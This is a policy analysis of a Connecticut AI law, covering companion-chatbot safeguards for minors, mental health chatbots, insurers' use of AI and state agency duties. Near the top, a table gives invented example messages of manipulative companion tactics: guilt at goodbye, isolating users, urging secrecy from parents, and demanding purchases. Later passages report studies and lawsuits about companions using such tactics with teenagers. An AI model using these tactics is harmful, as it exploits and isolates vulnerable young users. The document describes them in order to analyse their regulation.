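Section 6 also requires measures against manipulative techniques intended to extend a minor's use of the companion. The messages below are invented examples.

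| Technique | What a companion might write |
|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | "You sounded lonely yesterday. Come and talk to me." |
| Praising the user excessively | "That's the most brilliant question anyone has ever asked." |
| Mimicking a romantic relationship | "Good morning, my love." |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account | "You're going already? I'll be all alone." |
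| Isolating the user from family or friends, or fostering emotional dependence | "Your friends will never understand you as I do." |
| Encouraging the user to keep things from a parent or another trusted adult | "Let's not tell your mother about this." |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting frequent returns | "You don't need a break. Check in every hour." |
| Asking for a gift or purchase as necessary to keep the relationship | "We can only stay together if you upgrade." |

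Washington's law contains nearly the same eight items, as Gluck's comparison shows, but describes techniques that "cause" the chatbot to prolong an emotional relationship. Connecticut's law depends on whether someone intended to extend the interaction. A company can therefore defend itself by saying that its companion flatters people as an accident of training, and the Attorney General may need internal documents to prove otherwise.

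The final text also dropped "including, but not limited to" before the list. Rewards given at unpredictable intervals, like slot machine payouts, do not clearly match any of the eight items, although Oregon's law covers them. A separate Connecticut rule partly fills this gap. It bars optimizing engagement in a way that disregards the other safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this rule may reach beyond the listed outputs, but the rule still refers back to the list.

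### Parents' controls and users who look like adults

Operators must give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. The Act does not set a time limit or require a parent's permission. Parents cannot use the tools if they do not know about the account, and they may get no benefit if they never open the settings.

Section 6 gives operators a defense if, before providing the companion, they knew or had reason to believe that the user was 18 or older. The defense applies to the rules on the companion's behavior but not to the duty to offer parental tools.

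A 15-year-old in Bridgeport might enter a false birth date that makes them appear to be 19, which may give the operator reason to believe that the user is an adult. If the user writes a week later about a tenth-grade history test and a curfew, the operator also has reason to believe that the user is a minor.

The better reading is that an operator provides the companion each time the user returns, so it must consider new signs that the user is a minor, even if the user gave a false birth date at sign-up. The operator could argue that it provided the companion only at sign-up, and that the false date therefore protects it for as long as the account exists. But then one false date would defeat the "reason to believe" standard, which the Future of Privacy Forum thinks may require operators to consider context as well as direct knowledge of age. The act does not specify how strong the signs must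 be, or whether a self-reported birth date is enough in the first place.

### What the evidence shows about companions and minors

Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) reports that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion and 50% use one regularly, according to the nonprofit Common Sense Media. These figures came through legislators who were promoting a bill, and they don't measure whether companions harm teenagers.

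Tests with simulated minors come closer to the behavior that section 6 targets. In 2025, researchers for the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative spent 50 hours talking to characters on the app Character.AI from accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The researchers were looking for harmful interactions, so an ordinary child might have encountered them less often. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 later that year.

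Other research supports the rule on guilt and distress at goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with adults, such replies increased interaction after the goodbye by up to 14 times. They also made people angrier and more inclined to quit, so using them may hurt a company in the long run. The experiments do not show how teenagers would react.

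The deaths that legislators cite are the most serious evidence, although individual cases cannot show how common the danger is. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), a sponsor of a California bill on companions, said that the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times more than Raine did. That count alone does not distinguish encouragement from advice to call a helpline. The office also said the chatbot presented itself as the only one who could understand Raine's pain, which is close to the isolation that Connecticut's list describes.

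Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI companion. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Connecticut's protocol would have required referrals for a user who repeatedly and clearly spoke of suicide, but it would not have required the company to tell his parents.

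### Age checks, vague terms and overbreadth

Privacy advocates often object that protecting minors online means checking everyone's age, which can involve collecting identity documents or face scans from adults too. Section 6 avoids the most direct form of this problem by not requiring an age check. But an operator worried about the "reason to believe" standard may examine conversations for signs of age, which also raises a privacy concern. It could instead apply the minors' safeguards to all users, though this would suit a general assistant better than an app that sells romantic companionship to adults.

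The complaint about vague terms is stronger. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act leaves "evidence-based methods", "clinical best practices", "disordered eating" and "inappropriate emotional dependence" undefined. Some flexibility is useful, because a list of approved detection methods would soon be out of date. But that doesn't explain leaving "disordered eating" undefined, since California's newest law ties the term to widely adopted clinical standards. A small operator can't easily tell when encouragement becomes excessive praise, and sections 4 to 6 do not direct the Attorney General to write regulations that would help.

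IBTimes UK reported DLA Piper's view that the bill could amount to a ban on general chatbots for minors, since nobody can reliably stop a language model from ever producing a forbidden output. This objection applies much more to the earlier draft than to the Act, because a company can adopt the safeguards its industry regards as adequate even though it cannot guarantee that its model will never say anything romantic.

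Some companies may still decide that excluding minors is cheaper. That would be a loss for teenagers who use chatbots to study, and perhaps for isolated ones who find them comforting. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) links the growing use of companions partly to loneliness. The Act gives companies no incentive to keep serving these teenagers.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech because of its content, and section 6 restricts what a companion may say to a minor. The rule on sexually explicit interaction is probably the easiest to defend. The Supreme Court has long let states keep minors from some sexual material that adults have a right to see, and in 2025 it upheld age checks for pornography sites. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, had warned that the ruling would reach beyond adult content. In June 2026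 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio on its social media law for minors. NetChoice had listed its challenge to that law among its victories when it opposed SB 5. The appeals court's decisions do not bind courts in Connecticut.

Limits on nonsexual romance and excessive praise are harder for the state to defend. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. A company could argue that affectionate conversation deserves the same protection. Connecticut would probably reply that it is regulating a product designed to hold a child's attention, and that teenagers remain free to read any love story. That reply is strongest for limits on guilt trips and demands for money, and weakest for limits on praise, because a compliment expresses an opinion.

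Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to hold that it is, and the case settled before a higher court ruled on the question. Even if the output is not the company's speech, users could claim a right to receive it.

The required notice that a companion is AI raises a different issue because it compels companies to speak. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes NetChoice's November 13, 2026, lawsuit against New York's warning labels for social media. NetChoice argues that the state cannot force websites to deliver its messages. Connecticut's notice is less vulnerable to that argument because it states a fact about the product in words the company can choose. Courts generally give states more room to require factual disclosures than disputed warnings.

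### California, Washington and Oregon

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with such laws by June 2026, including Connecticut. Arizona's legislature also passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires a crisis protocol and a notice that a chatbot is not human when it could pass for one. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, and reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. It has no list of manipulative techniques like Connecticut's, but it lets people who suffer injury sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

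California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the much stricter Adam's Law on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Raine and replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Proposed state regulations would not accept a user's own statement of age. Colorado also requires operators to estimate users' ages.

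| | Connecticut | California, Adam's Law | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules for minors begin | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who gets the minors' protections | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Everyone, unless the operator determines age | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors |
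| AI reminder for minors | Hourly, if the companion could pass for human | Periodic | Hourly | Every three hours |
| Default time limit | None | One hour per session, two hours a day | None | None |
| Independent safety audit | No | Yes | No | No |
| Private lawsuits | Probably not | Yes, for actual harm | Yes | Yes |

Mondaq reports that courts in Washington can triple an injured person's damages, with a cap of $25,000.

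Under Adam's Law, a companion's memory of past conversations and its push notifications are also off by default for minors, though the memory rule is somewhat flexible from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings or the time limits. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is less strict. When a threat is credible and imminent, the operator may either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

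OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded objections to a companion bill. The American Innovators Network thought the costs would fall disproportionately on startups, while the Children's Advocacy Institute thought the bill too weak. Connecticut's version costs operators less because it requires no risk assessment, audit or age check, but it relies more on parents to find the controls and on the Attorney General to test the products.

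For the first half of 2027, though, Connecticut will have the more detailed rules. California's Adam's Law takes effect on January 1 and removes SB 243's duties toward known minors, but most of the replacements do not begin until July 1. During those six months, Connecticut, unlike California, will require safeguards against a companion that makes a 15-year-old feel guilty for logging off.

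## Health care: mental health chatbots, exemptions and research

The Act's few provisions on health care are scattered. Its rules on AI companions limit mental health services for minors and exempt some medical tools, and two other sections deal with research. Of these provisions, the limits on mental health services will affect the most people. The Act has no general rules for AI in medicine, and none for software that reads X-rays or drafts a doctor's notes.

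### When a companion may offer therapy to a minor

Under section 6, an operator needs measures to keep a companion from offering mental health services to minors, unless the companion meets all of these conditions:

- The company designed it to deliver mental health services.
- Its developers use clinical best practices.
- They have set clear lines of accountability for any harm it causes.
- The user, and the professional treating the user, can easily find out what it does, where its limits lie and how it handles data.
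- It displays a clear statement at the start of each interaction that it is not a licensed mental health professional.
- Nobody markets it as a substitute for one.

A general-purpose chatbot fails the first condition. If a 15-year-old asks the chatbot how to cope with panic attacks, the operator's safeguards should keep it from starting a course of counseling, though it can still suggest talking to a doctor or a parent. A specialized therapy app can qualify without anyone's approval, because the Act does not require a clinical trial, a license or professional supervision. The operator decides whether the app meets the conditions, and Attorney General Tong would have to prove that it does not.

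The reference to a treating professional probably means only that the information must be available to a minor's therapist if there is one, not that a minor needs a therapist before using the app. An operator could meet this requirement by publishing the information online.

During the House debate, Representative Gary Turco said of the bill's health safeguards that "the platform has to tell them that they are not a licensed medical professional", Keating reported. But in the signed text from the Connecticut General Assembly, the statement concerns only mental health, and section 6 requires it only for minors. A companion can tell a teenager what a rash might be without making the statement. The crisis protocol protects an adult who uses a companion as a therapist, but none of the six conditions applies.

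### Whether a breathing exercise is a mental health service

The Act defines a mental health service as anything an operator provides to "arrest, reverse, ameliorate or stabilize a patient's psychiatric disability". The definition lists counseling, medication, crisis intervention, peer support, and vocational and residential services. It also covers any other service that a human would need a license to provide.

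A wellness app that teaches breathing exercises could fall on either side of the line:

| What the app does | Is it an AI companion? | Is it a mental health service? |
|---|---|---|
| Plays recorded exercises | No, since nobody can talk to it | The question does not arise |
| Answers questions about breathing technique and nothing else | Probably not, since it is a narrow tool | Probably not |
| Remembers the user, asks about the day and suggests an exercise | Probably | Unclear |
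| Guides a teenager with panic disorder through a program to reduce the attacks | Yes | Yes |

An app that chats with users about their day is hard to classify. Its maker could argue that a student who is nervous about an exam is not a "patient" with a "psychiatric disability", and that nobody needs a license to teach slow breathing. The state could respond that the definition includes counseling and peer support, and that a sympathetic conversation followed by advice resembles both. The maker's argument fits the opening words of the definition better, but advertising the app as a treatment for anxiety would undermine that argument.

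Whether the companion rules apply also depends on what the app discusses with users. An app that explains how long to hold a breath can use the exclusion for narrow tools, but one that mainly discusses why the user feels anxious cannot.

The definition also has a drafting flaw. It covers only services that an operator provides, but the Act uses the same term for the help that a companion must refer users in crisis to. Read literally, the Act would let a company refer a suicidal user to its own chatbot. A court should reject that reading, because the referral has to follow clinical best practice.

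### Medical tools outside the companion rules

Two of the exclusions from the definition of an AI companion were written with health care in mind. One covers chatbots that a business uses only for listed purposes, including support for patient or resident care "in a facility". Under this exclusion, a nursing home could use a chatbot to tell residents when lunch is and pass their requests to a nurse. The chatbot would lose the exclusion if its vendor sold it to families as a friend for a lonely parent, or if residents also used it for purposes not on the list. The Act does not define "facility", so the same chatbot in a patient's own home might not qualify.

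The other exclusion covers systems that people use solely for treatment support, such as medication reminders, health education and guidance on managing a disease. A system loses it by doing any of three things:

- presenting itself as a human being
- using anthropomorphic (human-like) features
- aiming, by design, to meet a user's social or emotional needs

A service that texts a patient "Time for your 8 a.m. insulin" is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also calls itself Nurse Rosie, has a smiling face and says it missed the patient yesterday. The Act does not specify whether a human name or a pleasant voice alone is enough to lose the exemption.

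Losing an exclusion does not make a tool illegal. The tool may not even count as a companion, because it may not meet the basic definition or may fit another exclusion. For example, a reminder service with a cartoon face could still count as a narrow tool.

Some operators of therapy software might use the treatment-support exclusion to avoid section 6 entirely. For example, a clinic could give teenagers a chatbot with no name or personality that sets exercises between appointments, and the chatbot's operator could call this "clinical support". The state's best answer would be that software for treating depression is designed to meet an emotional need.

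### Trials of therapy chatbots

The Act does not define "clinical best practices", so evidence about what works will matter if the state challenges an operator. Most of the research is on chatbots based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled the results of controlled studies. In ten studies with 1,301 participants, chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups. An effect of that size means the average chatbot user has milder symptoms than about 66% of the control group (50% would mean no effect). The results varied considerably between studies. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants showed practically no difference.

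A review of 14 studies, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found similar short-term gains on depression and mixed results on anxiety. It cites an early trial in which college students used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks. Woebot relied mostly on scripted replies, so its results may not apply to chatbots that generate their own.

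The most important trial of those newer systems is Heinz and colleagues (2025), which the review *The Digital Mirror* also highlights. It enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used a generative chatbot for four weeks while the others waited. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among users and by 2.6 points in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations, which may not happen with an ordinary app. Because the comparison group only waited, the trial cannot separate the benefit of the therapy itself from the benefit of having something to talk to.

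*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs some of the researchers. Average symptoms of depression and anxiety fell substantially within ten weeks, but 57.2% of participants were in a group that did not respond. The study had no control group, and people often look for help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway.

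The closest match to the wellness app is *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study that randomly assigned 45 university students to a chatbot built to teach mindfulness skills, a general-purpose chatbot or a website. Students kept up the practice in 71.4% of weeks with the specialized chatbot, 42.3% with the general one and 53.3% with the website. The study was too small to establish a clinical benefit, and the differences in practice were only descriptive.

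Section 6 is about minors, but the participants in the Woebot, Heinz, Hull and Ye studies were adults or university students. The results are a weak basis for predicting how a 13-year-old would respond.

### Unsafe replies in a crisis

Studies of how chatbots respond to people in crisis usually use invented messages, since researchers cannot ethically leave a suicidal person alone with a chatbot. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies. Clinicians had rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk.

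Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) sent 29 chatbot apps a series of messages expressing a growing risk of suicide. None of the apps met the researchers' full standard for an adequate response, and 14 were inadequate even by a looser standard.

Developers have since replaced many of the models behind these products, so the failure rates may be out of date. The pattern McBain and colleagues found is still relevant to the Act, whose crisis protocol applies to statements that "clearly" indicate a risk. The chatbots they tested handled such statements best. The protocol may not cover ambiguous statements, which the chatbots handled inconsistently.

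### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is much stricter. It became law on August 1, 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025). The act bars companies from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

| | Connecticut, section 6 | Illinois |
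|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Everyone |
| Therapy by AI alone | Allowed on six conditions | Banned |
| A licensed therapist's own use of AI | No rule | Allowed for tasks such as scheduling, billing and notes |
| Self-help | Depends on the definition of a mental health service | Exempt if it is public and does not claim to be therapy |
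| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per willful violation | $10,000 per violation |

A therapist in Illinois may not let AI talk to clients in a therapeutic way, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions. If AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive a written explanation and give consent.

The studies of crises support Illinois's caution, and the state's law also protects adults, whom section 6 leaves out. But the ban also prohibits the kind of specialized chatbot that reduced depression in the Heinz trial. It may also push people toward general chatbots that were not designed for therapy and never claim to offer it. Connecticut keeps the specialized products available to teenagers but does not require companies to show that the products work.

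### A competition and a possible research network

Section 32 lets the state Comptroller help run a competition for AI that improves health and health equity, meaning fairer access to care and fairer results. The Comptroller may join the competition's steering committee during the fiscal year that ends on June 30, 2027, but receives no new money for it. The April amendment added this section and removed a planned AI program to improve health outcomes, according to the analysis published by the Connecticut General Assembly.

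The Comptroller may also give competitors data for building models that help patients and cut costs. The office administers the state employees' health plan, so insurance claims are a likely source, though the Act does not specify the source. The data must meet federal privacy rules and standards for de-identification, which means removing details that reveal who a patient is. Each competitor must first agree in writing not to try to identify anyone, not to use the data outside the competition without permission, and not to sell, transfer or license it.

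The agreement is necessary because people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. If only one 34-year-old in a small town had a rare operation, a neighbor might recognize the record. The Act sets no penalty of its own for breaking the agreement. It also does not specify whether a winner may sell a model trained on the data, so the agreement should cover that.

Section 16 lets legislative leaders each ask the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering for a fellow, whom the state does not pay. The fellows' tasks include evaluating the benefits of a statewide research collaborative, which the section does not itself create. In the collaborative, hospitals and other providers would develop trustworthy AI and train staff while protecting patients' privacy. The fellows' joint report is due on January 1, 2027, to the committees on commerce and consumer protection, but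 not the public health committee.

### Insurers' decisions about coverage

The Act does not regulate health insurers' use of AI to decide which claims to pay. The state's main guidance on this is the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024). In it, the department reminds insurers that existing laws on unfair practices and discrimination cover decisions they make with AI. It expects every insurer to have a written program that includes tests for errors and bias and a way to notify affected consumers. Insurers based in Connecticut must also file a certification every year, but none of these measures guarantees that a doctor will review a denied claim.

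The 2025 privacy amendments probably do little to help patients whose insurers deny their claims, because the state's privacy law exempts health records that federal privacy law already protects.

Legislators have tried twice to go further. An early version of a 2025 health insurance bill addressed the use of AI in place of a "clinical peer", a qualified health professional who reviews a denial, according to an analysis on LegiPlex (2025). The final law has no AI provision, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Health Insurance and Patient Protection* (2025) shows.

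The 2026 attempt was SB 342. Its committee version (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) would have barred insurers from using software to automatically deny or "downcode" a claim without review by a clinical peer. Downcoding means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. For instance, an insurer might pay $120 for a simple visit when the doctor billed $180 for a complex one.

The Senate weakened the bill before passing it on May 5. As amended, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Health Coverage* (2026) would have let insurers keep automating these decisions. They would have had to notify the doctor or hospital, but not the patient, within ten days and give a clinical reason. The provider could have appealed within 60 days. Insurers would also have had to report each year how many claims they downcoded, but the text did not clearly require them to count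 denials.

The bill reached the House calendar on May 6, the last day of the session, with seven House amendments on file. The Connecticut General Assembly's history for it ends there, so the bill died without a House vote.

Insurers dispute critics' description of the problem. Susan Halpin of the Connecticut Association of Health Plans said in InsuranceNewsNet's *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers* that decisions about health remain in the "domain of humans". If humans already make these decisions, the committee's version would have required little change from insurers. But Halpin promised human involvement only in "critical decision making", and an insurer might not consider a $60 reduction in a doctor's bill critical.

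Seven other states, including Illinois, Colorado and Washington, passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that all seven prevent an algorithm from making the final decision to deny coverage. It also lists Connecticut among the states with earlier rules, but neither the department's guidance nor the 2025 insurance law gives patients that protection.

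## State agencies, training and research, from July 2026

Since October 1, 2026, the Act has required state agencies to follow official policies when they buy AI or use it in ways that matter to residents. The state must also publish a fuller list of its AI systems by the end of 2026. Other sections require training courses, a working group and several studies, most of them due between December 2026 and February 2027.

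### The yearly list of AI systems

Section 37 adds three items to each entry in the yearly inventory that the 2023 law created, starting with the edition due by December 31, 2026. The Connecticut Department of Administrative Services keeps the existing inventory online, where the entry for a search tool at the state's Labor Department gives an idea of what the new items could add.

| Item | Entry for the tool |
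|---|---|
| Name and vendor | Azure AI Search, Microsoft |
| Use | Analyzes a data warehouse called "Integrity" to identify possible unemployment insurance claims |
| Makes or supports a decision | No |
| Impact assessment before use | Yes |
| Date of the last assessment | New item |
| Access to residents' personal information | New item; the answer is probably yes |
| Known risks to residents, communities and state employees | New item; one might be that the tool flags an honest claim |

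In unemployment insurance, "integrity" usually means preventing wrong payments. The tool therefore probably looks for suspicious claims, but a reader has to guess this.

The "No" in the third row is doubtful. The question is whether a system makes, informs or materially supports a "conclusion, decision or judgment", and a tool that picks out claims for staff to examine informs a judgment. The inventory also has a "No" for software that gives students' written answers scores that teachers can accept or override. Of the 28 systems listed, only a cybersecurity product has a "Yes". Section 37 requires the department to set definitions and reporting standards for agencies, so it could specify that scoring and flagging count as informing a judgment.

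The inventory lists "Yes" for an impact assessment for all 28 systems but does not include the findings. The new date will show which assessments are old. The item on risks may add less, because an agency has to list only the risks it knows about, so an agency that never looked for any can leave it nearly empty. Agencies also have to supply each item only "to the extent practicable based on available data".

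The state updated the previous edition of its *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory* on December 8, 2025, so the first edition with the new items may not appear until the last weeks of 2026.

### An assessment posted 60 days ahead

Section 38 allows an agency, or a contractor acting for it, to use AI to deliver public assistance only if it follows policies set by the Department of Administrative Services and the Office of Policy and Management, the governor's budget office. The same condition applies to any use that will materially affect people's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare, and to every purchase of AI technology.

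An agency that buys an AI system must also complete an impact assessment, send it to the Department of Administrative Services and post it online at least 60 days before putting the system into use. If the Labor Department bought a program to flag suspicious unemployment claims and wanted to start using it on March 1, 2027, it would have to post the assessment by December 31, 2026. Unions and lawyers for the unemployed would then have two months to read it and object, but the Act does not require the Labor Department to reply or to delay the program.

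Much of this process already existed. The State of Connecticut's *AI in Connecticut State Government* describes a procedure in which an agency submits a request for any new or unclear use of AI and completes a "Responsible Use Assessment" for higher-risk projects. A state AI Board of experts in technology, law, policy, ethics and security evaluates the proposals. Section 38 requires an assessment for every AI purchase it covers, whatever the risk, and requires agencies to publish it in advance. The public can therefore see a problem before the system affects anyone, which is not possible with the yearly inventory.

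Section 38's definition of AI technology leaves out cybersecurity tools, data analytics tools and systems in which AI is "incidental and not determinative". The wording leaves unclear whether AI must be incidental in all three or only in the systems. If only in the systems, the Labor Department could avoid section 38 altogether by calling its claims program a data analytics tool. The better reading is that the condition applies to all three, because almost any program that flags people analyzes data, and legislators can hardly have meant to exempt the tools most likely to affect someone's benefits.

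Second, the duty to post an assessment applies when agencies "procure, purchase or acquire" a system, so it may not cover systems they develop themselves. The existing inventory includes one such system, a chatbot that the state's criminal justice information agency developed. The 2023 law would still require an assessment of a system like this, but an agency could argue that it does not have to post the assessment 60 days ahead.

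An earlier version of the Act barred the state from using AI to modify or impair a collective bargaining agreement, according to the bill history published by the Connecticut General Assembly. The April amendment removed that provision, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. Governor Lamont told CT Mirror in July that he wanted state employees to know "that nobody's going to lose their job", and promised training and human oversight. The Act does not guarantee that state employees will keep their jobs.

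### The Connecticut AI Academy

Section 17 requires the Board of Regents for Higher Education to establish a "Connecticut AI Academy" for Charter Oak State College, the state's online public college, by December 31, 2026. The college already had one, which opened in January 2025 in partnership with Google and offered residents a month of free training in generative AI. Connecticut Public (2025) described it as something Maroney and Lamont agreed on while they still disagreed about regulation.

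The existing course is for residents aged 18 and over, according to CSCU's *Leading the Change*, published by the state's college and university system. The Act requires a much wider range:

- courses and resources for people aged 13 to 20
- help for small businesses and nonprofits that want to use AI in marketing and management
- courses that the Labor Department and local workforce boards can build into their own training
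- courses and videos for schoolteachers and administrators, developed in consultation with teachers' unions
- a course in "durable skills", meaning skills such as communication and problem-solving that stay useful when the technology changes

The academy must also award certificates and badges, and help places that offer free or cheap public internet access to provide information and mentoring.

The college had begun to expand before the Act passed. CSCU's *Charter Oak State College, Business-Higher Education Forum, and Axim Collaborative Expand AI* (2026) announced in March that the academy would add training for small businesses and school districts, with two outside partners. The college also advertised for a coordinator to start in the spring. CT Mirror reported in May that learners will be able to earn credentials that build on one another over three years under the plan. The Act therefore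 partly writes into law what the college was already doing, so the December deadline is easier to meet, but the Act deserves only some of the credit for the expansion.

Several agencies must publicize the academy. Since October 2026, the Treasurer has had to try to tell parents about it if their children have money in the state's Baby Bond Trust, a fund for children born into low-income families. From January 2027, the Labor Department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits, and other offices must inform small businesses, residents of public housing and parents in home visiting programs for young children.

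David Ferreira, the college's provost, expected about 1,000 people to enroll, but the academy received 1,700 requests in two weeks. Government Technology's *Connecticut Colleges Add AI Degrees, Certificates to Meet Demand* reports that 3,500 residents have completed the program. That is a good result for a free online course, but it does not show whether the course helped anyone find a job or do their work better.

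Connecticut may get better evidence from a separate project with RAISE US, a national organization it joined in 2026. RAISE US has raised about $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and wants to judge its programs by the jobs they create instead of by enrollment. Connecticut was still designing its pilot program in July, CT Mirror reported. Representative Hubert Delany, who co-chairs the legislature's AI caucus, told CT Mirror that the test would be whether constituents "actually feel the difference when they need it".

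### The working group and its February deadline

Section 18 creates a temporary working group to advise the legislature on AI. Legislative leaders and the governor appoint its 16 voting members. The Act reserves six seats for people from the AI industry, related industries or industries that use AI, and two for small businesses. Union representatives, academics and members of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering, an independent body that advises the state, have two seats each. The General Law Committee's chairs may choose anyone with relevant experience for the last two seats.

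Business therefore has half the votes, and no seat is reserved for a consumer, civil rights or parents' group. The committee's chairs could use their two appointments to correct this. The Attorney General and other officials take part without a vote.

Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026), dated Wednesday, September 2, reports that the group held its first meeting "this week", so it either met its August 31 deadline or missed it by a day or two. Voting members attended, so at least some appointments had been made. Maroney and Lemar lead the group with Vince Wilczynski of the science academy. Members agreed to review the state's existing AI laws by asking what the state should start, stop and continue doing.

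Their report is due on February 1, 2027, five months after that meeting. Section 18 gives them a long list of subjects, and these could matter most:

- **General-purpose models.** The group must propose legislation to regulate the use of models that can do many different tasks. The 2025 bill lost its rule on such models in the Senate.
- **A technology court.** The group must develop proposals for a court that would hear disputes about AI, data privacy and other technology. The Act itself would send it few cases, because only the Attorney General can sue under most of its rules.
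- **AI agents.** These are programs that act for a user, for example by placing orders. If a florist's agent orders 4,000 roses instead of 400, somebody has to pay for the mistake, and the group must recommend how to divide liability when agents act for small businesses.
- **A permanent advisory council.** This could revive part of the Technology Advisory Board that the Senate dropped in April.

The group has only five months to draft a law on general-purpose models and design a court, which is very little time, especially with only a legislative committee's administrative staff to rely on. It can meet its deadline with short recommendations, but legislators would then have to do most of the drafting during the session.

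### The study of jobs and other plans

A study of AI's effect on Connecticut's workers should help the working group. Section 29 assigns the study to the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut, which must report by January 1, 2027. The researchers must assess how the state can track job losses associated with AI, and how AI may affect entry-level jobs, women and groups underrepresented in the workforce. They must also plan for several scenarios, from low to high AI use, and recommend changes to training and other programs.

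The study is needed because the available figures are mixed. The governor's office counted more than 11,000 jobs in the state since August 2024 that explicitly called for AI knowledge, 40% more than in the previous year, according to CT Mirror. That count measures demand for a skill, not the jobs that employers cut or never advertised. The Connecticut Office of the State Comptroller's *Connecticut Economic Update* (2026) put the state's unemployment rate at 5.0% in April and called it uncertain whether full adoption of AI would leave workers better or worse off.

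The researchers had seven months from the signing, and by their deadline layoff notices will have included the new question about AI for at most three months. They can recommend what the state should measure but will have little new data to analyze. The Comptroller's office expects the study in 2027.

The legislative leaders' science fellows must report on the same day. According to the General Law Committee's report (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), they are meant to give leaders nonpartisan technical advice. Their work overlaps with other parts of the Act. The Act uses almost identical words to require both the fellows and the working group to consider test sites for safeguards against the misuse of AI. The fellows must also plan high-performance computing for businesses and researchers, while the Office of Higher Education plans it for researchers and students.

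The Office of Higher Education must also work with an alliance of colleges to hold an annual research symposium and a quarterly meeting on workforce needs, match students with companies' AI projects, and run an annual public competition to solve problems that state agencies identify.

Since July 2026, public schools have been required to teach computer science, including AI. Teacher-training programs may cover the responsible use of new technologies.

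The state's next four-year economic strategy, due in July 2027, must include a plan to foster AI, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing. By January 2028 the state's chief data officer must find and publish government data that businesses and others could use in AI systems, after removing personal details where necessary.

### Duties without money

Agency heads warned in March that SB 5 gave them work for which the governor's budget had no money. The final text published by the Connecticut General Assembly does not appropriate money for the agencies' duties. Seven of its new provisions tie an agency's work to "available" or "existing" appropriations, which lets the agency do less if money is short. The remaining duties have no such limit.

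The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026), an estimate by the legislature's budget staff, gives an idea of the amounts involved. These are its figures for the fiscal year that ends in June 2027:

| Duty | Estimated cost | Limited to available or existing money? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, assessments and purchases of AI (sections 37 and 38) | $514,840 | No |
| University study of jobs (section 29) | $200,000 to $500,000, once | No |
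| AI program with colleges (section 31) | $150,000 | Yes |
| Notice to unemployed people about the academy (section 19) | $1,000, once | No |
| Telling Baby Bond parents about the academy (section 30) | None | Yes |
| Working group (section 18) | None | No |
| AI Academy (section 17) | No estimate | No |

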